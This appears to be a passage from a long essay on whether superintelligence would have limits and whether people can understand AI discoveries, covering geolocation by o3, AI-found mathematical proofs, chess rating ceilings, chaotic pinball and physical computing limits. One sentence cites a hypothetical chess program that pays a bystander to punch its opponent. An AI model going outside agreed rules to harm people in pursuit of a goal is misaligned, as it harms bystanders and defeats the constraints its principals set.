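| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong in fourth place |
| The house with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

When Alexander added that the river photograph was from 2008, o3 put the Mekong first, though it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from where the photograph was taken. It had reasoned that the river is less brown than it used to be because dams upstream now trap silt, an explanation anyone can follow once they hear it.

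Other people's results were mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes a test in which a reader called Disordered Fermion gave o3 Alexander's instructions and ten photographs. Four answers were within about 3 km, although o3 needed a second question to get that close in Jerusalem. The other six were off by 230 to 10,500 km, and in the worst, o3 placed central Illinois in Japan. For another reader's photograph of Kyrgyzstan, o3 guessed Colorado, over 6,000 km away. Fermion noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb because it fits both the Nepalese trail and Piper's beach.

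o3 also looks less mysterious when compared with expert players. Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr master, lost to it only narrowly, and a few people who tried the same pictures beat its score. Alexander thought those pictures were too easy to separate the best players. But on GeoBench, a standard set of geolocation tests, the leading AI systems were about equal to human professionals.

Alexander concluded that o3 was using cues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky, and was "just very, very smart". This is probably right, though the reasons o3 gave may not be what produced its guess. Alexander had felt that it settled on the border region too quickly for those reasons. But an expert who can't fully explain a guess need not have a higher kind of mind. The champion Trevor Rainbolt once located a picture that showed nothing but blue, and said he "could never explain"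 how.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Checking and understanding are more clearly separate in mathematics than with photographs. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem to be sure the computer checked the right statement, but does not have to read the proof.

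In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and reading a line every five seconds, day and night, would take nearly three years. For now, mathematicians can tell that the proof works but not why. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

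People have understood other AI proofs much sooner. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a function of many yes-or-no inputs is simple enough and isn't nearly constant, then at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary one. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an Anthropic model. By the time Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), experts had understood the proof, and four computer scientists had written an exposition of it. Aaronson hadn't yet understood it himself. He believed it because of the Lean check and because he trusted those experts, which is how most people believe most theorems.

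### From machine proof to human explanation

People have sometimes improved on a machine's results. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and a central hypothesis of the field was that no method could lower the exponent. An Anthropic employee asked a Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Without further human input, it instead found methods that lower the exponent for 3SUM and for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

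Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that they then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm. Their version has an exponent of 1.9992. For a million numbers, this would save only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overheads, but many researchers had believed any such gain impossible. In a paper dated nine days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, Karingula and Lovett (2026) gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents, which they developed with the help of AI agents.

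Anyone who remembers school algebra can now follow the central trick, which is a way to compute many sums of the form *ab* + *cd*. Computed directly, each sum takes two multiplications. Karingula and Lovett get each sum from seven products, by adding six of them and subtracting the seventh so that the unwanted terms cancel. Only the seventh product belongs to that sum alone. Each of the other six is shared among *k* different sums, so together they add only 6/*k* multiplications per sum. With *k* = 81, the smallest value their proof uses, the total is about 1.07 multiplications per sum. Preparing the shared products takes many additions, but for large enough problems the method still reduces the total work.

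Claude's algorithm was also close to what people already knew. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models her group's old notes and two published papers. Each model found the key step in under half an hour, but without the notes, neither found it in three attempts.

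A proof can look incomprehensible at first and then become less so. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for certain systems of equations in which 99% of the equations can hold at once, even finding a solution that satisfies 1% of them is intractable in general. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She called the proof's main construction "some alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI.

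Moshkovitz then spent most of her time on the proof, working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. After about three weeks, by the end of the month, she could explain the proof she had called alien and was lecturing on it. In her summary, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Podcast about the Topic*, she describes the innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in the field, so other specialists know where to begin.

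David Harvey made slower progress with another of the October results. He and Joris van der Hoeven had designed the fastest known method for multiplying very large whole numbers, and most experts believed that no better type of bound was possible. OpenAI's model found one. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he writes that after two weeks of very hard work he understood only a small fraction of the paper on the new bound. Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes and could answer detailed questions about it. Its first explanations didn't help him, but he kept asking and gradually began to understand parts of the argument.

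By December, vitalik.eth's *What AI math is like* (2026) had given a step-by-step account with diagrams. The usual fast multiplication method applies a Fourier transform to the digits of each number, multiplies the results point by point, and reverses the transform. The new method arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions and carries out steps along several dimensions at once. It saves a little work by processing huge batches of these combined steps together. A reader can understand this outline without being able to check the details.

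Harvey's experience involved a short chain of translators. An unreleased model found the method, a public model explained it, and a person understood part of the explanation. The translator can be a weaker mathematician than the discoverer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), judges that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. An expert can test such a translator by asking it questions whose answers he can work out himself.

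### Too many proofs to digest

People can also be slow to understand proofs written by other people. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. With some other famous theorems, he gave up and trusted the authors.

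Simpler versions of AI proofs can appear quickly. In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to solve certain logical puzzles. Within days, two computer scientists posted proofs that were easier to follow, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Even if people can understand every proof, they could fall further behind. If each of the 372 results took one team three weeks, a single team would need more than 21 years to work through them all. A hundred teams would need about eleven weeks, but each would have to know the right field, and more results would arrive in the meantime. Moshkovitz's three weeks may also be a low estimate, since she had already spent years on the problem.

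Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned about this in September. They argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is only a means to understanding. In the past, a famous solution was a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers too fast for this to happen, and that ideas conceived by AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

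Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, and suggests that interpreting an AI's work may take many people. Both sides assume that people could understand the proofs if enough of them did the work. The medallists worry that too few will, because they lack time or because a finished solution earns them little credit. People would then be as ignorant as if they were incapable of understanding, but more mathematicians, better teaching or slower releases could fix this, whereas no such change would enable a chimpanzee to understand the proofs.

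### Whether a wider gap would be different

These cases suggest that people can understand some of what a machine does even when it outperforms them. In chess and mathematics, people have learned some of what the machines found, though often late and often with another machine's help. But there are several reasons to expect that a wider gap would make this learning harder.

Games and proofs have clear rules, so people know when a machine has succeeded. Moshkovitz could spend weeks on a baffling construction because the Lean check had already given her good reason to think it worked. If an AI proposed an equally baffling plan for a country's economy, nobody would know whether it was worth weeks of study.

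The mathematical systems also learned from human mathematics. The 3SUM algorithm builds on an identity published in 1981, and its readers had known the surrounding papers for years. A superintelligence might develop a body of ideas without starting from human work. AlphaZero did something like this in chess, and grandmasters could still learn from it, but the researchers had selected the concepts they learned for being teachable.

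How far today's AI systems surpass people also depends on the subject. o3 played GeoGuessr about as well as professionals, and people had come close to the 3SUM answer on their own. Chess programs get far better results than any human, but chess is one small game, and a short line of play is enough to show why many of their moves are good. A machine that was as far ahead in every subject might combine ideas from more fields than any one person knows.

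Machines that make more advanced discoveries might also explain them better, so people need not find them harder to understand. Nobody knows whether the discoveries or the explanations will improve faster. Researchers could find out by recording how long it takes specialists to be able to explain each major AI proof without the machine, and whether that time grows as the models improve. The proofs of 2026 cover too few months to show a trend, and the ones people have explained are probably the easier ones.

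## From higher levels to no upper limit

Even if people couldn't understand anything a superintelligence did, it might still be unable to do many things. The conclusion that its capability has no upper limit therefore needs separate support.

### Failing to find a limit

People who point out that we know of no limit to a superintelligence's powers often argue as if they had shown there is none. Logicians call this an argument from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false.

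Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only when you would probably have found it. If you look around a small room and see no elephant, there isn't one, because you would have noticed it. But if the gap argument is right, we would be unable to identify a superintelligence's limits even if it had some, and the worse we are at judging it, the less we learn from failing to find them. Suppose we would miss a limit 95% of the time if there were one, and that we initially think a limit is as likely as not. A search that finds nothing would then raise the chance that there is no limit only from 50% to 51%.

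Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Kevin Kelly asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" in a passage reproduced in the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. A lack of evidence wouldn't show that humans are at the limit, and the post gives some evidence that they aren't. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a large brain uses a lot of energy, and human neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring would start to drown out their signals. None of this applies to a computer, so it would be a strange coincidence if these obstacles had stopped our ancestors at the highest intelligence possible. This is good evidence that minds well above the human level are possible, but it doesn't support the conclusion that their capability would be unbounded. The post accepts that no mind could solve every conceivable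 problem.

Even an endless series of levels wouldn't show that any one machine could have unlimited capability. The whole numbers go on forever, but every one of them is finite. If engineers could always build a more capable machine than the last, each machine would still have limits that a later one would exceed.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in the next two examples are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them in real minds.

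Suppose we measure a mind's capability by the share of all diseases it could cure, and a mind at level *n* has a capability of 1 − 1/2^*n*. Level 1 can cure half of all diseases, level 2 three quarters, level 3 seven eighths, and level 10 all but about a thousandth. Each level is more capable than the one below, and there is no highest level, but capability never exceeds 1, which would mean curing every disease.

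Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If successive levels add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 10 at level 12,367 and eventually passes any number you choose. The gap argument relies on only two gaps, and even if we could measure both exactly, we couldn't tell from them whether the series has a ceiling.

The second example is about understanding. Suppose each level understands half of what the next level does, and this share halves again with every further level. If humans are at level 5 and a machine is at level 15, humans would understand only about a thousandth of what the machine does. Yet with the capabilities from the first example, humans could cure 96.9% of diseases and the machine 99.997%, a difference of only about three percentage points. We therefore can't infer from how little we understand of a mind how far ahead of us it is, or whether its capability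 has a ceiling.

Watching a machine improve can also reveal little about whether its capability has a limit. Ord points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, which levels off. In the standard equation for such a curve, a quantity *A* grows at the rate *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *k* sets the speed and *K* is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000, then at *A* = 10 the quantity is still growing at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling, and that share falls to half only at *A* = 500. The ceiling would therefore be very hard to detect from early measurements. Ord allows that self-improving AI systems might level off only at many times their starting capability.

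### Chess has a ceiling

There is a limit to how well chess can be played. The number of possible positions is finite and the rules prevent a game from going on forever, so in every position there is a best result that a player can force, whatever the opponent does. Even a superintelligence could not force a better one. This limit exists even though nobody has worked out perfect play and the number of possible games is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

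To see how far below it people are, we can use Elo ratings. If *D* is the difference between two players' ratings, then

weaker player's expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With equal ratings, each player expects half the points. With a difference of 200, the weaker player expects 24%.

Vinding puts a beginner's chess rating at about 300 and the highest human rating, reached by Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. He cites estimates of around 3600 for the best possible machine. In steps of 200 points, Carlsen is about 13 steps above the beginner and fewer than 4 below the best possible machine. These figures place the best human chess player more than three quarters of the way up the range, whereas Urban drew humans near the bottom of his staircase of intelligence.

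A small difference in ability near the upper limit can still decide almost every game. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score 1.7%, equivalent to about seven draws and no wins in 200 games. So even if humans were near the limit in some activity, they might lose to a machine nearly every time.

The figure of 3600 is only an estimate, and others are much higher. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Frederic Friedel's estimate that an essentially unbeatable machine would be rated roughly 4000 on the human scale. An extrapolation from chess programs gives 6872. It starts with a program that looks 20 half-moves ahead and plays at about 2894, then adds 66.3 points for each further half-move up to 80, by which point most games are over.

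| Estimated rating of perfect play | Steps of 200 points above Carlsen | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| 4000 | 5.6 | 0.16% |
| 6872 | 20 | One point in about 9 billion games |

On the highest estimate, there are more steps above Carlsen than below him, which reverses Vinding's comparison. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every extra half-move of foresight improves play as much as the last, while programs near the ceiling would have fewer mistakes left to correct. The lower estimates are also uncertain.

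Human and machine ratings aren't directly comparable, because a rating describes results against other players in the same pool. If you added 1,000 points to every chess program's rating, the formula would predict the same results between programs. Programs and people have to play each other before they can be put on one scale. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, recalls that designers of chess machines had few chances to arrange such games and had to forecast how strong their machines would be on the human scale. Today these games would reveal little, because a program that wins 100 out of 100 could be 1,200 points ahead or 4,000.

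Perfect play doesn't have a single rating. In a drawn position, many moves may preserve the draw. A perfect player who chose among them at random might draw with a fairly good amateur, while one who always chose the move hardest to answer would usually win. Neither makes a mistake that changes the result, but the second would have a much higher rating. If a perfect player won 10 games in 100 against today's best program and drew the other 90, its rating would be only 35 points higher than the program's.

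Elo ratings can rise without limit, even though a player can't score more than 100% of the points. A player who takes 99% of the points from an opponent is about 800 Elo points ahead. At 99.9% the lead is about 1,200, and at 99.99% it is about 1,600. The rating can therefore keep climbing while the score barely changes. For the same reason, a rising measure of capability doesn't by itself show that capability is unlimited, because that depends on what the increase means in actual results.

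One reply is that the world is much richer than a chessboard. An agent that already plays chess as well as possible might still win by going outside the rules, like the program in Arbital's example that pays a bystander to punch its opponent. This is a good reason not to infer a ceiling for the world from a ceiling in chess. But it doesn't show that the world has no ceilings, since chess is vastly richer than tic-tac-toe and both have ceilings.

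### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". It describes two kinds of task in which a superintelligence could do little better than people. People are already almost perfect at the first kind, such as tic-tac-toe. The second kind, which includes many predictions about chaotic systems, is so hard that no amount of intelligence would help much. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, so it soon becomes a large one.

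Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The ball moves without friction at a constant speed. Heninger calculates how a small error in the ball's path changes after one bounce.

1. A ball that isn't aimed at the exact centre of a disk has a path that would pass the centre at some distance *b*. If the disk has radius *R* and the ball strikes it at an angle *θ* from head-on, then *b* = *R* sin *θ*.
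2. A small error *db* in the path changes the angle by *dθ* = *db*/(*R* cos *θ*). Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, this is at least *db*/*R*.
3. The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, but on the other side. The error in its direction is therefore 2*dθ*, or at least 2*db*/*R*.
4. The ball then travels at least the distance *L* between two disks. By the time it arrives, it is off its expected path by at least (2*L*/*R*) × *db*.

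With disks of radius 2 centimetres that are 5 centimetres apart, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce makes the error at least five times as large. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, is then at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk could miss it entirely.

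Better instruments extend predictions surprisingly little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3 bounces before the error exceeds 2 centimetres. A player who can place it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, can predict only about 11.

Heninger argues that nobody could ever do better than atomic precision, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The more exactly you fix an object's position, the less exactly you can fix its speed. This seems to put the limit too low, because the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an initial error as small as about 10^−17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. In practice, heat and the roughness of the disks would cause larger errors. But even a precision of 10^−17 metres would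 add only about ten bounces. Heninger's exact number is therefore doubtful, but the conclusion holds, and no mind could predict 30 bounces.

Weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson write that forecasts become useless after about ten days, when they are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for the place and season. A superintelligence with better instruments and models could forecast further ahead, but each extra day would be harder to gain than the last.

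### Steering instead of predicting

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, connects these limits on prediction to limits on skill. To do many tasks well, you have to know what each choice will lead to. Where nobody can know this, greater intelligence brings no improvement.

Good pinball players get high scores anyway. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the disks where its motion is chaotic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually looks like this, and that it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to escape.

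Readers made a similar point in the forum's discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. People can put up a tent for a wedding next summer even though they can't predict whether it will rain. One reader suggested that a well-designed machine would look for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Another argued that chaotic systems are also easy to steer, because small pushes have large effects later.

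In the pinball example, suppose a player could correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce. The error would grow to roughly half a millimetre before the next correction, and the player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. If the player stopped making corrections, the ball would be out of control after about four bounces. One of the forum's readers concluded that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention. Another added that it becomes much harder if other agents are watching the system and correcting it in their own favour.

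It is less clear how far chaos protects people from manipulation. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder to control a person precisely for a long time. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain amplifies uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about actions. A manipulator also may not need precision. A swindler who emails a million people will find 100 victims if one person in 10,000 replies, without having to predict which ones will.

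Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence could predict more than what it could achieve. Chaos would matter most when the superintelligence could act only once or had to wait a long time between actions.

### Problems that no program can solve

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises several objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond us. Two are that intelligence may have a fundamental limit and that some problems may take too much computation.

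Some mathematical limits hold for any computer. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could do this. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. This is true however intelligent the programmer is, and it applies to any superintelligence that runs on a computer.

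This limit may hardly matter in practice. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but a superintelligence could still work out whether a great many individual programs stop. It could also write programs that it knew would stop, as human engineers do.

Other problems are solvable but take too long. One example is chess on larger and larger boards, with no rule that limits the length of a game. Computer scientists have proved that the time needed to find a perfect move grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the board. If the time doubled with every added row, a computer a million times faster than ours could handle only 20 more rows in the same time, which, as with pinball, is a modest gain from a huge improvement in the machine.

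Many supposed limits of this kind are unproven assumptions. In October 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted two of them, the 3SUM hypothesis and the exponential-time hypothesis. Experts had tried and failed to lower the exponent for 3SUM, which was some evidence that it couldn't be done, but not proof. So showing that a superintelligence couldn't solve a problem quickly requires a theorem.

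A superintelligence may still be very capable where a theorem limits what it can do, because an agent seldom needs the perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through thousands of towns can be extremely hard, but computers routinely find routes that are only a percent or two longer. Chess programs likewise beat every human, although they haven't solved chess.

### The limits of matter

A computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics limit how much it can compute. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers two ways computing power could grow. Engineers could make the same amount of matter compute more efficiently until it became computronium, the best computer that anyone could make from that matter. Or they could turn more and more matter into computers, expanding no faster than light, until they had used up everything within reach. Hutter notes that some physical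 theories, taken by themselves, would allow infinite computation in a finite time, but he thinks the laws of physics as a whole probably rule this out.

These limits are extremely high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Hutter reports estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the human brain, which weighs a little more than a kilogram. Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer, which would have to turn its entire mass into energy and would be as hot as an exploding star. But even a machine a billion billion times slower than his limit could perform more than a million billion times as many operations per second as a brain.

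Larger computers also have a drawback, because signals take longer to cross them. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. If a computer the size of the Earth thought a million times faster than a person, a message from one side to the other would seem to take nearly 12 hours. With delays that long, the machine might work more like a civilisation than a single mind.

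A better program can do more with the same computer, so a limit on computation isn't the same as a limit on intelligence. Whether intelligence itself has a maximum depends partly on how we define it. Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the mathematical version, an agent receives a score between 0 and 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler environments have more weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent's total score can't exceed 1. The ideal agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, has the highest possible total, but it would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it.

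On this definition, intelligence has a maximum, but a different scale could keep the same agents in the same order and give them scores that rise forever. In the first invented example, the minds' capabilities never pass 1, but their level numbers have no upper limit. We therefore can't use Legg and Hutter's measure to work out how much more the best possible machine could do than we can.

### How close people are to the limits

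A limit far above human level would make little practical difference to us. Sotala's central question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is how far AI could surpass people despite such limits. Some critics had argued that because the world is so unpredictable, intelligence beyond a certain point would be of little use. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but answers that humans needn't be close to them.

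Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament about world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, made more accurate predictions 300 days ahead than the others made 100 days ahead. They had no secret information and, on most questions, no special expertise. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes, while a computer model can include thousands. Sotala argues that if some people can predict events three times as far ahead as others, a machine that could weigh many more causes at once might predict them further ahead still.

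He adds that what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments. Political forecasts three to five years ahead are now little better than chance. Perhaps nobody will ever do better, or perhaps we are in the position of weather forecasters before modern meteorology.

Sotala also looks for signs that greater intelligence stops being useful near the top of the human range. One long study followed people who had scored in the top 1% on tests of ability in their youth. Of the lowest quarter of this group, 3.8% later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group with one-in-10,000 scores, 19% did. The benefits of greater ability therefore don't seem to stop within the human range. But the most talented children may also have had better schools and more encouragement,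 and a patent is a rough measure of achievement. The study also can't show what happens above the human range.

Recent forecasting contests between people and machines might suggest that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) covers questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best AI models have probably matched superforecasters on a separate test. If machines caught up with the best people and then stopped improving, both may have reached the limit.

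The tie doesn't show this, because two runners can be level without either running as fast as a human can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that we can only compare forecasters with one another, because a high rate of correct answers means little until we know how hard the questions were. For example, anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that were certain and wrong. The best possible average depends on how much of the outcome is due to chance. It would be 0.5 if every question were a fair coin toss, and 0.18 if every question had one outcome with a true chance of 90%. For questions about elections or wars, we don't know the true chances, so we don't know the best possible score. The superforecasters averaged 0.25 after their first year, which might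 have looked like the limit. By the end of the second year, according to Sotala, they had reached 0.07, though the questions were not the same.

Averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts is a simple way to check whether they have reached a ceiling. If the average is reliably more accurate than either team, neither team has been making the best possible predictions. If it is no better, both might be at the ceiling, or they might be making the same mistakes because they read the same news.

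### Which limits are known

Some of these limits are theorems, which no discovery could overturn. Others follow from the laws of physics as we know them. A superintelligence might learn that those laws are incomplete, just as eleventh-century knowledge of physics was too incomplete to explain an air conditioner. For many of the abilities people care about most, nobody has established a specific limit.

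| Task | Is there a ceiling? | Where is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes, proved | People already reach it |
| Chess | Yes, proved | Estimates run from about 3600 to 6872 |
| Deciding whether any given program stops | Yes, proved | No program can do it in every case |
| Predicting the simplified pinball | Yes, given known physics | Somewhere between about 12 and 22 bounces |
| Computing with a kilogram of matter | Yes, given known physics | About 5 × 10^50 operations per second |
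| Forecasting world events | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Persuading people, or inventing technology | Probably | Unknown |

Taken literally, the unbounded conclusion is false, because there are things that no machine could do. Its defenders could instead claim that a superintelligence would have no limits that mattered in practice. That might be true of computing power, where the physical limit is far above us, but it is false of predicting pinball. We don't know whether it is true of persuasion or technology. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines a machine that could do everything ten trillion unusually clever people could do working together at 100 times normal speed. Such a machine couldn't predict the weather a year ahead or write the checker that Turing proved impossible, but it would still be far more capable than humanity.

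## Using the gaps to predict AI progress

A ceiling far above the human level doesn't determine how soon machines will approach it. People have also used the gaps between animals to predict this. They reason that if all humans are close together on the scale of intelligence, AI will go from matching the least able people to outperforming the most able in a very short time.

### Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein

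The forecast began with a diagram in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He first shows intelligence as people know it from everyday life, on a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then draws a longer line that continues far to the right, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near its left end and the last two nearly touching.

He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps a few minor genetic differences made Einstein's brain work better. He thought the "brain-design-distance" between the village idiot and a chimpanzee was far greater. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be much farther to the right.

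Yudkowsky gave no dates in the essay and didn't estimate how long AI would take to get from one point to the next. He wanted to show how much room there may be above Einstein. His examples of minds above Einstein came from science fiction, such as computers the size of Jupiter, and he admitted that fiction isn't evidence.

Some readers of the blog Overcoming Bias asked what the line measured. One accepted the order of the four points but wanted to know whether Einstein was 20%, three times or ten times smarter than the reader was, since each answer would be right on some scale. Another pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the mouse should be very close to Einstein on the line.

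Anna Salamon suggested that the diagram combined two scales: how much design effort it takes to produce a mind, and how much that mind can accomplish. Humans are clearly close together on the first scale, because evolution took far longer to produce the differences between chimpanzees and humans than the differences among humans. It is less clear that they are close together on the second, because Einstein transformed physics, while the village idiot has contributed as little to it as a chimpanzee.

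Yudkowsky agreed that the second scale was less obvious, but he doubted that the two would differ as much as his readers thought. He warned that anyone can make Einstein look far above other people by choosing a measure such as the number of times a person has invented general relativity. He was interested in what produces accomplishments rather than in the accomplishments themselves. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, he would achieve much less than the other, even though their minds were the same.

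*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses the diagram to forecast AI progress. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, someone who spaces the points evenly will expect it to reach an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, it might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander, who wrote the essay, attributes this argument to Yudkowsky and once found it very convincing. But it depends on the assumption, not contained in the diagram, that minds with similar brains take engineers similar amounts of work to build.

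### A yard full of rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) argues that this assumption is wrong. She asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can go several hundred miles an hour, and others can barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than any of them. Because the other cars are so similar, you might expect that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best.

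But a slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Someone could fix it in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done, whereas getting from the first car that could go two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries.

Grace thinks the least and most intelligent humans may differ in the same way, as worse and better copies of one design. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people always carry more of them than others. If many of these mutations affect the brain, human intelligence will vary a lot whether better brains are easy or nearly impossible to design. She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody thought AI was about to overtake living humans when it passed the level of dead ones long ago.

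One reader replied that computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is the best anyone has managed to design. With so much effort going into AI, it would be strange if developers had an excellent design but only broken copies of it.

Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. To find out whether the crossing would be quick or slow, people had to look at what machines had done.

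### How long machines took to cross the human range

Alexander had once used Go as an example of AI crossing a gap quickly. In 1997 one of the best Go programs beat an 11-year-old after being given a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Data that Grace had collected changed Alexander's mind. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, nearly as long as computers had existed. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. He concluded in 2017 that in field after field, computers had taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding by human standards.

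One of several explanations Alexander considered was that people may use very little of their brains' power for chess. He compared a novice to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be almost as far from using the brain's full power as she is from using the computer's, which would make the human range in chess very wide. Alexander noticed that this doesn't work for driving. Driving uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

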